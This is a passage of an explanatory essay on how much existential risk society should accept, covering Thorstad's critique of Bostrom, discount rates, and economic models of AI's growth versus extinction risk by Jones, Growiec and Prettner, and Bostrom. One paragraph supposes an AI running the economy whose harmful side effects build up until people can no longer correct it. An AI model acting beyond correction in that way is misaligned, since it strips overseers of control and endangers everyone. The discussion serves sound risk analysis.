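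In comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's post of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Ord agreed that this problem deserves more attention. One of his proposals is a constitution for humanity that would give each generation a smaller share of a fixed risk budget than the one before. The generation that wrote the constitution would get the largest share, which looks self-serving, but it may also have the least time to reduce the dangers it already faces.

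#### What one safer century is worth

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calculates the value of reducing the risk in this century alone. His simplest model assumes that every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r*. The expected future is then worth (1 − r)/r centuries, or four centuries at a risk of 20% and 999 centuries at 0.1%.

Halving this century's extinction risk adds half a century of human life on average, whatever the initial risk. If the risk is 20%, halving it raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 2%, halving it raises the chance by only one percentage point, but survival is worth fifty centuries. A higher risk leaves more to remove but shortens the expected future in the same proportion. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only one century on average.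 That could still mean billions of lives, but far fewer than Bostrom's 10¹⁶.

If someone can instead remove a particular danger permanently, the benefit depends on the background risk. If the danger carries a 10% risk per century and everything else adds another 10%, removing it raises the expected future from four centuries to nine. If everything else adds only 0.1%, removing it raises the expected future from about nine centuries to 999. The gain is smaller when the background risk is high because people saved from one disaster are likely to die soon in another.

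Thorstad applied this to a published calculation about a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1% of its original level. If that risk was 2% per century, the original method gave a cost of about 12 cents per year of life saved. Adding a total extinction risk of 20% per century raised the cost to $50, and assuming that the programme helped only in the present century raised it to $250. At that cost, the programme would be less cost-effective than the best global health charities, which save a year of life for about $100. It would still easily meet the standards of many governments, which value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars.

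Thorstad's remaining criticism is that a long future may contain far fewer people than Bostrom assumed. He cites a projection that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born if present fertility trends continue. If extinction would end 8 billion present lives and prevent 30 billion future ones, a technology that saved a million lives would justify an extinction risk of about 1 in 38,000, compared with 1 in 10 billion using Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives. But nobody can know birth rates thousands of years from now, and even a 1% chance of Bostrom's scenario would add 10¹⁴ expected lives and make the limit very strict again.

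### Why a dangerous future loosens the limit

Suppose a technology offers a benefit worth one year of humanity's present welfare and carries a one-off risk of extinction. In Thorstad's simple model, these results oddly imply that the highest acceptable risk depends on how dangerous the future will be anyway.

| Extinction risk in every century | Expected future | Highest acceptable one-off risk |
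|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 centuries | 1 in 400 |
| 1% | 99 centuries | 1 in 9,900 |
| 0.1% | 999 centuries | 1 in 99,900 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1 million centuries | 1 in 100 million |

Extinction this year would be a far greater loss if the future will otherwise be safe than if humanity will always face a high risk, because under constant high risk people would probably not have lasted much longer. Ord makes much the same point in *The Precipice* and notes that people who think the risk is low usually treat this as a reason not to work on it.

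This seems backwards as a rule for society. A person with a fatal illness may reasonably stop worrying about cholesterol, because they can't cure the illness. But much of humanity's background risk comes from things people do. If every new danger loosened the limit for the next one, a reckless society could justify new risks by citing the ones it had already created. Two countries that each created a 10% risk of extinction per century could each claim that their own risk mattered less because of the other's.

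The calculation is a good guide for someone who can change only one risk, such as a donor choosing a charity. A government, or several governments acting together, should compare whole sets of risks and ask what the future would be worth if all the risks in a set were reduced. Expected deaths among people alive today also limit how far the threshold can rise. A 1 in 400 risk of extinction means 20 million such deaths, however short the future would have been.

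### Whether the danger will pass

All of this assumes that the risk stays the same forever. Ord replied to Thorstad that Bostrom's argument needs only a small chance, such as one in a million, that the risk will eventually drop to a very low level. The nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years, so risks of around one in a billion a year occur in nature. An action that reduces the risk today only has to help humanity survive until that later drop, not cause it.

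This is a good answer to the charge that Bostrom made a mistake, but a chance of one in a million is too low to support his figure. Multiplied by 10¹⁶ lives, it gives 10¹⁰ expected lives, only slightly more than the number of people now alive. A 10⁻⁸ reduction in risk would then save 100 lives in expectation, not 100 million. Ord's own guess was much higher than one in a million, and his reply depends on that guess or on futures with even more lives than Bostrom's.

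A larger chance of safety would greatly lower the highest acceptable risk. Suppose the risk per century is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. Someone who used the average risk, about 10%, would expect a future of nine centuries. But averaging the lengths of the two possible futures gives about 500 centuries, nearly all of it from the safe case. For the technology in the table, the highest acceptable risk would then be about 1 in 50,000, compared with 1 in 900 using the average risk. A decision-maker who uses a single best estimate of future risk can therefore set a limit that is much too loose.

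*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum essay, makes a similar argument. It supposes a 10% chance that humanity could ever reach almost perfect safety, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill everyone first. Together these make preventing extinction 100 times less valuable, which hardly matters if the future could contain 10⁵² people. A commenter replied that the case for reducing risk now also assumes that powerful technology will remove the other dangers instead of adding to them. Ord also accepted that people might worry about relying on the unlikely but enormous futures that supply most of the expected value. Someone who ignores small probabilities could reject the argument for that reason.

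#### The time of perils

Under the time of perils hypothesis, the risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that many civilizations might go through such a time after inventing technology powerful enough to destroy them. Ord pictures humanity walking along a narrow ledge, with a cliff on one side and a drop on the other.

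The value of reducing extinction risk depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. Thorstad assumed a risk of 20% per century during that period and calculated the value of cutting the present century's risk by a tenth. The figures below give that value in centuries of human life.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
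| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the danger never ended, the same action would be worth 0.1 centuries. After two dangerous centuries, humanity would have a 64% chance of surviving to enjoy the safe period, but after fifty the chance would be only about 1 in 70,000. Thorstad compares humanity to someone with a 20% daily chance of dying. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving it, but if it lasts a year, they might do better to enjoy the time they have.

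Thorstad considered three reasons to expect a short time of perils and found none convincing:

- **Wisdom.** People may become more patient, more united and better at cooperating. But India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's population, so uniting everyone would make the benefits of safety less than seven times larger for their governments. That might help a lot, but even a 20-fold fall from 20% would still leave a risk of 1% per century.
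- **Wealth.** The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more of their income on safety. His model links danger to consumption, however, while most pessimists blame new technology. It also assumes that societies divide their resources well between consumption and safety, although each country would prefer the others to pay.
- **Space settlement.** People on other planets could survive an asteroid impact on Earth. But Ord put the natural risk at 1 in 10,000 for the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks, so removing natural risk entirely would hardly change the total. Distant colonies might escape some man-made disasters too, but settling other stars would take many millennia.

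Thorstad left aside the possibility that artificial intelligence could end the danger by helping a single body manage all the other risks.

These objections make it hard to be confident that the danger will pass soon, but they don't give us enough confidence that it will last to justify a loose limit on risk. Suppose the risk is 20% per century, with a 10% chance that it falls to 0.1% after two centuries and a 90% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries of expected survival, 17 times as much as if the risk were certain to stay at 20%.

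For someone sure of the short time of perils, the expected future would be worth about 640 centuries, and the limit for the technology that brings one year's welfare would be 1 in 64,000. For someone sure that the risk will stay at 20%, the limit would be 1 in 400, even though both face the same danger this century. A decision-maker can only control the risk in nearby years, so a yearly limit may be the most practical rule, but choosing that limit requires a view about the distant future.

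### Discounting the future

Economists often avoid such long calculations by using a discount rate. Oxera's *A formula for success* (2020) gives the British government's formula:

r = δ + L + μg

δ stands for impatience, L for the risk of a catastrophe that would wipe out the benefits of a policy, and μg for the expectation that people will be richer later, so that an extra pound will matter less to them. The three added up to 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and less after that. μg is a reason to give less weight to future money, but not to the lives of richer people.

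Impatience and the risk of catastrophe are easy to confuse because they enter the discounting formula in the same way. Quiggin (2006), in *Stern on discounting and risk*, points out that individuals have good reason to discount the future fairly heavily, since they may not be alive next year. A community usually outlives its members, so its discount rate should be much lower and reflect only dangers such as nuclear war.

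The Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government, followed this approach. It found no good reason to value future people's welfare less just because they will live later, so it discounted their welfare only for the possibility that they won't exist, at an assumed rate of 0.1% a year. It then added the effect of economic growth, so if consumption grew by 1.5% a year, the discount rate for money would be 1.6%.

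Read as an extinction risk, 0.1% a year means a 9.5% chance of extinction within a century, which the Review said seemed high. The Review assumed the 0.1% rate in order to weigh costs and benefits, and offered no study of asteroids, wars or diseases to support it as a forecast. But in its 2016 annual report, the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation concerned with global catastrophes, treated the rate as an estimate. On that estimate, a typical person was more than five times as likely to die in an extinction event as in a car crash.

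The arithmetic is correct for anyone whose yearly risk of dying in a crash is below 1 in 5,000. The error was to compare a risk measured from millions of real accidents with a number that economists had chosen for a model. A high assumed risk was also the cautious choice for Stern's purpose, because it gave less weight to future people and so made spending on them now harder to justify. As a claim about the chance of extinction, the same number is alarming, and its original use doesn't make it a cautious estimate.

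#### Impatience and the chance of survival

Suppose a disaster in 500 years would kill eight billion people. At Stern's rate, there is a 61% chance that humanity will still exist then, so the disaster counts as about 4.9 billion deaths. With an impatience rate of 3% a year, it counts as only about 3,000, even if those eight billion people are certain to exist. Someone who applied the 3% rate to the whole future would value that future at about 33 years of present welfare, and would accept a 3% risk of extinction in return for one extra year of present welfare.

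Many philosophers reject this kind of discounting because they see no reason why a death should matter less just for happening later. Others have defended it, or something close to it, partly to avoid the conclusion that the distant future outweighs the present. Thorstad suggests that people who are pessimistic about extinction don't need this discounting. A risk of 20% per century works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, more than twice Stern's, without treating anyone's life as less important.

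A discount rate based on extinction should change when the risk changes. If a policy would permanently halve the risk, an economist who kept using the old rate would undervalue the future that the policy makes possible. There is no such reason to lower a rate based on impatience, because a safer world doesn't make people more patient.

A fixed rate like Stern's also leaves out uncertainty about the risk. At 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another 10,000 years. If there were a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in a million a year, humanity's chance of lasting that long would rise to about 1 in 10.

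## What economic growth could justify

The acceptable risk depends on what society gains as well as on the discount rate, which sets how much the future counts. The examples so far have assumed a gain. The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate the gain from a technology that could make everyone much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), he supposed that artificial intelligence could raise economic growth to 10% a year but might also kill everyone. American growth has averaged about 2% a year for the past 150 years.

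In the simplest version, a planner acting for everyone decides how many years to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10% and carries the same risk of extinction. When the planner switches the AI off, the growth and the risk end, and the survivors keep their final level of consumption for ever. To simplify the mathematics, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the risk arrive at once.

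### The rule for when to stop

If the growth rate is *g* and the yearly extinction risk is *δ*, running the AI for *T* years multiplies consumption by e^(gT) and leaves humanity a chance of e^(−δT) of surviving. The planner chooses *T* to make the following as large as possible:

e^(−δT) × u(c)

Here u(c) is a person's wellbeing in a year at consumption *c*, and being dead counts as zero. One more year of AI brings a chance *δ* of losing u(c). It also raises consumption by *g*, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one extra unit of consumption. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger than the loss. Dividing both by c × u′(c) shows that the time to stop is when

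v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) = u(c)/(c × u′(c)) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for an average American. US government agencies value preventing a death at around $10 million. Spread over the 40 years that a 40-year-old might still live, that makes $250,000 a year, or about six times average consumption of $40,000.

The value of a year of life rises as people get richer, because an extra purchase matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists describe with a coefficient, γ. If γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and if γ is 3, a quarter as much.

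| Coefficient | Years of AI at 1% risk a year | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk | At 2% risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | stop at once |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | stop at once |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | stop at once |

The published answer of one in three comes from the first row. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the table shows how the answer depends on the assumptions and isn't a guide to how long anyone should run a real AI.

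### Why doubling the risk reverses the decision

If the first year of AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, each person has a 1% chance of losing all later years of life. Each of those years is worth six years of consumption, so the risk is as bad as permanently losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that AI adds. At a 2% risk, the loss is 12%, more than the 10% gain, so the planner never starts using AI.

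The loss equals the gain at a yearly risk of 1 in 60, whatever the coefficient, because the first year's decision depends only on the present value of life. A modest change in that value would also reverse the decision. If a year of life were worth more than ten years of consumption instead of six, even a 1% yearly risk would be too high.

When the yearly risk is below 1 in 60, strangely, a planner with logarithmic utility accepts a higher total risk from a safer AI, because the planner runs it for longer. At 0.5% a year, the planner would run the AI for 140 years, until consumption had grown more than a millionfold, and the total risk would reach 50%. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%. With a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2, the total never exceeds about 5%, however small the yearly risk, and with a coefficient of 3 the maximum is about 3%.

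The rule also implies that rich and poor people should disagree about how long to run the AI. With a coefficient of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run it for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11%, while someone with twice the average would not want to run it at all.

This growing caution depends on extra consumption becoming less valuable as people get richer. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety research and other uses, and it gives every unit of AI services the same weight at every date. In that model, unlike in Jones's, growth doesn't make safety more valuable relative to consumption.

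### Why unlimited wealth barely helps

In Jones's second model, society either adopts the AI permanently, with a single risk of extinction at the start, or does without it and keeps growing at 2% a year. The table shows the highest one-off risk that the planner would accept.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
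|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 27% |

Unlimited consumption means the AI makes everyone infinitely rich at once, an extreme form of the singularity. With exactly logarithmic utility, infinite wealth brings infinite wellbeing, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this conclusion unappealing, and it is a good reason not to rely on logarithmic utility for very large gains.

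With a coefficient of 2, no amount of wealth can raise wellbeing above a certain ceiling. If an average American's wellbeing today is 6, doubling their consumption raises it to 6.5, and the ceiling is 7. Risking a life worth 6 for a chance at 7 makes sense only if the risk of death is below one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling anyway, so the AI's main benefit is to get them there sooner, which lowers the highest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

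### Longer lives

The limits rise sharply if the AI also halves the yearly risk of dying from ordinary causes, from 1% to 0.5%, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Additional years of life don't lose value the way additional consumption does. Jones describes mortality and extinction as "in the same units", since each person can die of cancer or in an extinction event.

Most of the increase comes from longer lives, and the rest comes from faster growth. Jones discounts the future at 1% a year on top of mortality, so the total yearly discount is 2% without the AI and 1.5% with it. A constant stream of wellbeing is then worth 50 years without the AI and about 67 with it. A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so longer lives alone would justify a 25% risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the subject of the next section, examines this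 tradeoff for people who are already alive.

The calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to stricter limits. For example, if extinction also destroyed something worth ten times as much as the whole future in the model, the limit would fall from 29% to 2.6%.

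### What future generations change

In the first model, population size and the discount rate don't affect the decision, because future people share in the higher consumption for ever. Jones's limits are therefore much looser than Kent's, which are based on future lives but not on lasting gains.

In the second model, future generations have less to gain because they would become rich without the AI. When Jones gives the future more weight, the limit for unlimited consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a coefficient of 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with a coefficient of 3. The limit approaches zero as the discount rate does.

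If the AI also halves mortality, giving the future more weight has the opposite effect and raises the limits above 90%. This result is less convincing than it looks, because Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow half a percentage point faster every year forever. After 1,000 years there would be about 148 times as many people as without the AI, and the planner takes the gamble largely for the sake of those extra people. Jones argues that endless population growth isn't essential, and gives another example in which the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long. There, a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a risk of up to 50%, which is still very high but well below 90%.

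### When the danger comes later

In Jones's second model, AI either kills everyone when society adopts it or never does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) also considers dangers that arrive later. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.) An AI that ran the economy might serve people well for decades until harmful side effects built up, and by then people might be unable to correct it.

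Growiec and Prettner compared growth of 30% a year under such an AI with 1.75% without it. In their main case, with a discount rate of 3% and a coefficient of 1.5, a planner would go ahead only under strict conditions:

- If the only danger is immediate, the risk of extinction must be below 0.28%.
- If extinction is certain to happen eventually, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If the yearly risk climbs towards a ceiling as consumption grows, the ceiling must be below about 1 in 11,000.

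If the yearly risk instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption and had no ceiling, the planner would never go ahead.

The first two conditions are equivalent. At a discount rate of 3%, everything that happens after 196 years makes up 0.28% of the value of the future, so certain extinction in 196 years is as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction now. At a discount rate of 0.2%, the limits tighten to 3,567 years and 0.08%.

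#### Why their limit is so much stricter

Growiec and Prettner's planner accepts only 0.28%, which is surprising because Jones's limits were 4.9% and 1.9% for planners with higher coefficients and less growth to gain. The results differ because the limit depends on how much better present life is than death. Death has a value of zero in both models, but present life has a different value in each.

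Jones set that distance using the values that US agencies place on preventing deaths. Growiec and Prettner used the ratio of present consumption to the minimum needed for survival. Their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. If a typical American spends about $47,000 a year, the minimum is about one dollar a year, far less than anyone could live on. The last column of the table repeats their calculation for an immediate risk, but uses Jones's value for a year of life, which is six years of consumption.

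| Coefficient | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Growiec and Prettner's limit | Limit with a value of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner emphasise that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion, but at the higher coefficients much of that sensitivity comes from the enormous implied value of life. Few people would give up 430 years of consumption for one more year of life, so 0.28% is not a realistic limit for a planner who considers only what the model includes. It might still be about right for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the sum of individual deaths. Growiec and Prettner also warn that people's ordinary attitudes to risk may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

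### How much to spend on reducing the risk

A risk can be low enough to justify going ahead and still be higher than it should be, which is why British safety law requires companies to keep reducing tolerable risks. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that society will develop AI regardless and calculated how much to spend on making it safer. The calculation counted only people now alive.

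If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity to limit that risk, though Jones notes that this doesn't show 4% was the right amount.

The best amount also depends on what the money achieves. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, Jones finds that

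s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones uses a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1%, and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying the three gives 1.8%, the share of its income that society should spend on safety.

In the full model's main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over ten years without safety spending. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.67%. If society also counts a future generation as large as the present one, the best share rises to 29.5%.

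Nobody knows how well such spending would work, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations. In a third, it was zero because the risk was small or the spending achieved little.

The zeros result partly from the assumption about how spending reduces risk. In the main case, the first 1% of GDP removes only about 0.7% of the removable risk, which rules out cheap precautions that work well. At a total risk of 0.1%, optimal spending in the model is zero, even though that risk means about eight million expected deaths worldwide. A few inexpensive safety measures would surely be worthwhile at that level of risk.

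Growiec and Prettner asked instead how much people would give up to be certain of a good outcome. Even with logarithmic utility, their planner would sacrifice 87.5% of consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, consumption would return to its starting level in about seven years, so for this planner the sacrifice amounts to delaying the boom by that long. But the cut would begin immediately, and many people could not survive on an eighth of what they consume today.

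In slides from August 2025, Jones suggested that spending a much smaller sum, a third of 1% of American GDP, or $100 billion, was straightforward to justify. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020.

### Who gains and who decides

So far, a single planner has compared average gains with a risk that everyone shares, but AI might make some people very rich and leave others poorer. Suppose someone has an even chance of consuming ten times as much as they do now or half as much. With a coefficient of 2, their wellbeing would be 6.9 if they won and 5 if they lost, an average of 5.95, compared with 6 today. They should refuse the gamble even with no risk of extinction, although it would multiply their consumption by more than five on average.

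*Hedging the Singularity* (2026) develops this point in a model with ordinary households and the owners of AI. Households that are risk-averse enough would veto AI even if stopping it were costly and the owners gained enough to compensate them. The possibility of compensation does little for households that cannot secure it in advance. Sharing the gains could therefore make people willing to accept more risk, but it would not make the AI less dangerous.

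Consumption may also be a poor measure of what people would gain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects that models based only on consumption, total utility or survival leave out much of what would make life good in a world with very advanced AI. If people lost their sense of purpose along with their jobs, they would gain less than a 55-fold rise in consumption suggests.

Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR), that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. In the first model, lowering the risk-aversion coefficient from 2 to 1 (logarithmic utility) raised the acceptable total risk from 4% to 33%. An entrepreneur deciding whether to take the gamble could therefore sincerely believe it was worthwhile, even if most of the people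 exposed to it would reject it.

Competition can lead to even greater risks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual tasks. A planner would require a larger benefit before deploying than either rival would, because the planner counts a catastrophe as a loss to both. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that firms race when the market is large enough, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that stayed out would still face any extinction risk its rivals created, so holding back alone offers little protection. Society may therefore run a far higher risk than any competitor would accept if it could decide for everyone.

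### Whether stopping is safe

Jones's models also assume that humanity faces no risk of extinction without AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that this assumption is wrong if any dangerous technology already exists. Faster progress might then lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and making societies rich enough to pay more for safety. They find that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is typically above zero and may be high.

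Adopting the AI would then be another case of taking a one-off risk to end a recurring one. If existing weapons carry an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, an AI that ended this danger fifty years sooner would lower the total extinction risk even if adopting it carried a one-off risk of 1%. The planner could then justify adopting it without placing any value on higher consumption.

This requires good reason to think that the AI would remove the danger. Growiec and Prettner note that it might instead add to other risks, for instance by helping someone design a deadly disease. They also expect the risk from an AI that nobody can control to be far larger than the risks it might remove. At a one-off risk of 10%, the AI in the example would have to end the danger from weapons about 105 years sooner to offset that risk.

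## When waiting also costs lives

If a technology could greatly lengthen people's lives, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have lived much longer, even if humanity faced no other extinction risk. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Each person's risk of death recurs every year and adds up to certainty, just as a constant yearly risk of extinction does for a species. This can be an argument for taking a one-off risk, because people keep dying while they wait for the technology to become safer.

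Nick Bostrom develops this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The paper considers when people should launch superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if it might cure disease and ageing but might also kill everyone. Bostrom compares launching it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers have. The patient's daily risk of dying is small, but it accumulates. An operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but if it succeeds, the patient gains years of better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, which would mean living with the disease for longer.

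Bostrom's earlier work is the source of the figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, but this paper counts only people who already exist. It leaves the interests of later generations for future work.

### Now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have a yearly risk of death of about 0.07%, and if that risk never rose, they would live for about 1,400 more years on average. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises average life expectancy whenever

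(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, giving people 60 years instead of 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk would rise to 67%. In Jones's model, the limits rose for the same reason when AI lengthened lives.

Like Jones's model, the calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader pointed out that it would therefore support killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. This is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction, since the survivors could have children, yet most people would find it horrific.

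Bostrom replied that the model was not meant to show that a risk of up to 97% is "acceptable". He said it shows only that launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and does not account for how the gains and losses are shared. That description is fair, so the 97% should not be read as a threshold for acceptable risk. It is the risk above which launching would no longer raise life expectancy, and launching at a lower risk could still be wrong for many other reasons.

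### When the one-off risk is falling

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* credits a simple timing model to Binder (2021), which considers only whether humanity survives. Humanity faces a background extinction risk of δ a year, and a successful launch would end it. The launch itself carries a one-off risk *P*, which falls over time. If people launch after *t* years, humanity's chance of surviving both dangers is

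e^(−δt) × (1 − P)

Waiting improves the second factor but worsens the first. If *P* falls at a constant rate *r*, the best time to launch is when

P = δ/(δ + r)

Suppose the one-off risk is 10% today and falls by 5% of itself each year, which makes *r* about 0.051, and the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting for the first year lowers the one-off risk by half a percentage point, to 9.5%, and adds only about 0.1 points of background risk. The gain shrinks as the one-off risk falls, until another year of waiting adds as much risk as it removes. By the formula, this happens after about 32 years, when the one-off risk is 1.9%, so that is the best time to launch. Humanity's total extinction risk would then be 5%, compared with 10% if people launched immediately.

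In this model, waiting forever is never the best choice, however dangerous the launch, because a constant background risk would eventually cause extinction anyway. This conclusion would not hold if people could reduce the background risk to almost nothing by other means.

An individual government might launch much earlier. If it thought it had a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, and cared only about its own survival, then by the same formula it would do best to launch at any risk below 16%. At a 10% risk it would launch immediately, although humanity would do better to wait for decades.

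### The same example for people now alive

Bostrom's own timing model replaces humanity's background risk with each person's risk of dying. That risk is *m₀* a year before the launch and *m₁* after a successful one. With life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years, *m₀* is 2.5% and *m₁* is about 0.07%. If people launch after *t* years, their average life expectancy today is

(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

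The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second counts the years after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of living to see it. Launching immediately is best whenever the one-off risk is below

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk falls by 5% of its current value each year, this limit is about 32%. A 10% risk is below it, so people concerned only with their own life expectancy should launch at once. Waiting a year would cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point but give each person a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch.

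| | Launch at once | Launch after 32 years |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's total extinction risk | 10% | 5% |
| Average life expectancy of people now alive | 1,260 years | about 635 years |

The facts about the technology are the same in both columns, but the best choice differs because a year's delay exposes humanity to a 0.1% chance of extinction and each person to a 2.5% chance of death. Humanity can survive those deaths because new people are born, but that doesn't help someone who dies while waiting.

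The 2.5% death rate is also too high for the next few years, since the 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8% of the world's population. Bostrom's model gives everyone the same risk of death every year, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. With a death rate of 0.8%, the highest risk at which launching immediately is best falls from 32% to about 12%. Launching immediately is still narrowly best at a risk of 10%, but at 20% it would be better to wait for a while.

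### Impatience and better lives

Most people care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. With a discount rate of 3%, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years, and one of 40 years counts as about 18. Discounting therefore reduces the value of the longer life people might gain far more than the value of the life they would risk to get it. The table applies the formulas in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to three sets of assumptions.

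| What people value | Break-even risk if the alternative is never | Launch at once below this risk, if it falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life, all counted equally | 97% | 32% |
| Years of life, discounted at 3% | 44% | 23% |
| Discounted years, with life twice as good after launch | 72% | 37% |

The 97% therefore depends heavily on giving full weight to years that are centuries away. Assuming a better quality of life after the launch raises the limits again, but only up to a point. With a 3% discount rate, people should still wait if the risk is above 52%, even if that life would be infinitely good, because waiting improves their chance of reaching it.

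Impatience can also favour an earlier launch. If superintelligence only made lives longer, people who cared less about the future would always choose to wait longer. But if it also made life much better, waiting would postpone that improvement, and impatient people mind the delay more.

People may also value extra years less when they already expect many. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. He allows for this with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, based on research in health economics. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth of its current level each year, with the other assumptions as in the table's last row, this adjustment lengthens the best wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years. Launching then would still carry a 21% risk.

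A coefficient of 0.26 implies little caution, because someone with it would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double the discounted value of their remaining life. Anyone who finds this reckless can use a higher coefficient, which would give a stricter limit.

### Pausing at the right moment

So far, we have assumed that the risk falls at a steady rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use it to help with their work. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the next twelve, before progress slows to 5–10% and eventually 2%. The risk would nearly halve in the first 16 months. At a steady 5% a year, the same reduction would take almost 13 years.

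This makes a short pause just after AGI arrives especially valuable. Suppose AGI is five years away and the risk today is 20%. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best pause afterwards is about nine months. If people can choose the date, the best plan in the model is to build AGI immediately and then pause for 16 months, a strategy Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In both cases, the risk at launch would be roughly 10%.

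The case for the pause depends on an assumed burst of safety progress. If the risk started at 20% and fell by a steady 5% a year instead, people now alive would do best if AGI were launched almost immediately. The case for building AGI faster doesn't require the burst, but it does require counting only people now alive. If only humanity's survival counted, AGI were available today at a risk of 20%, and the background risk were 0.1% a year, the best pause on the same schedule would be about 33 years.

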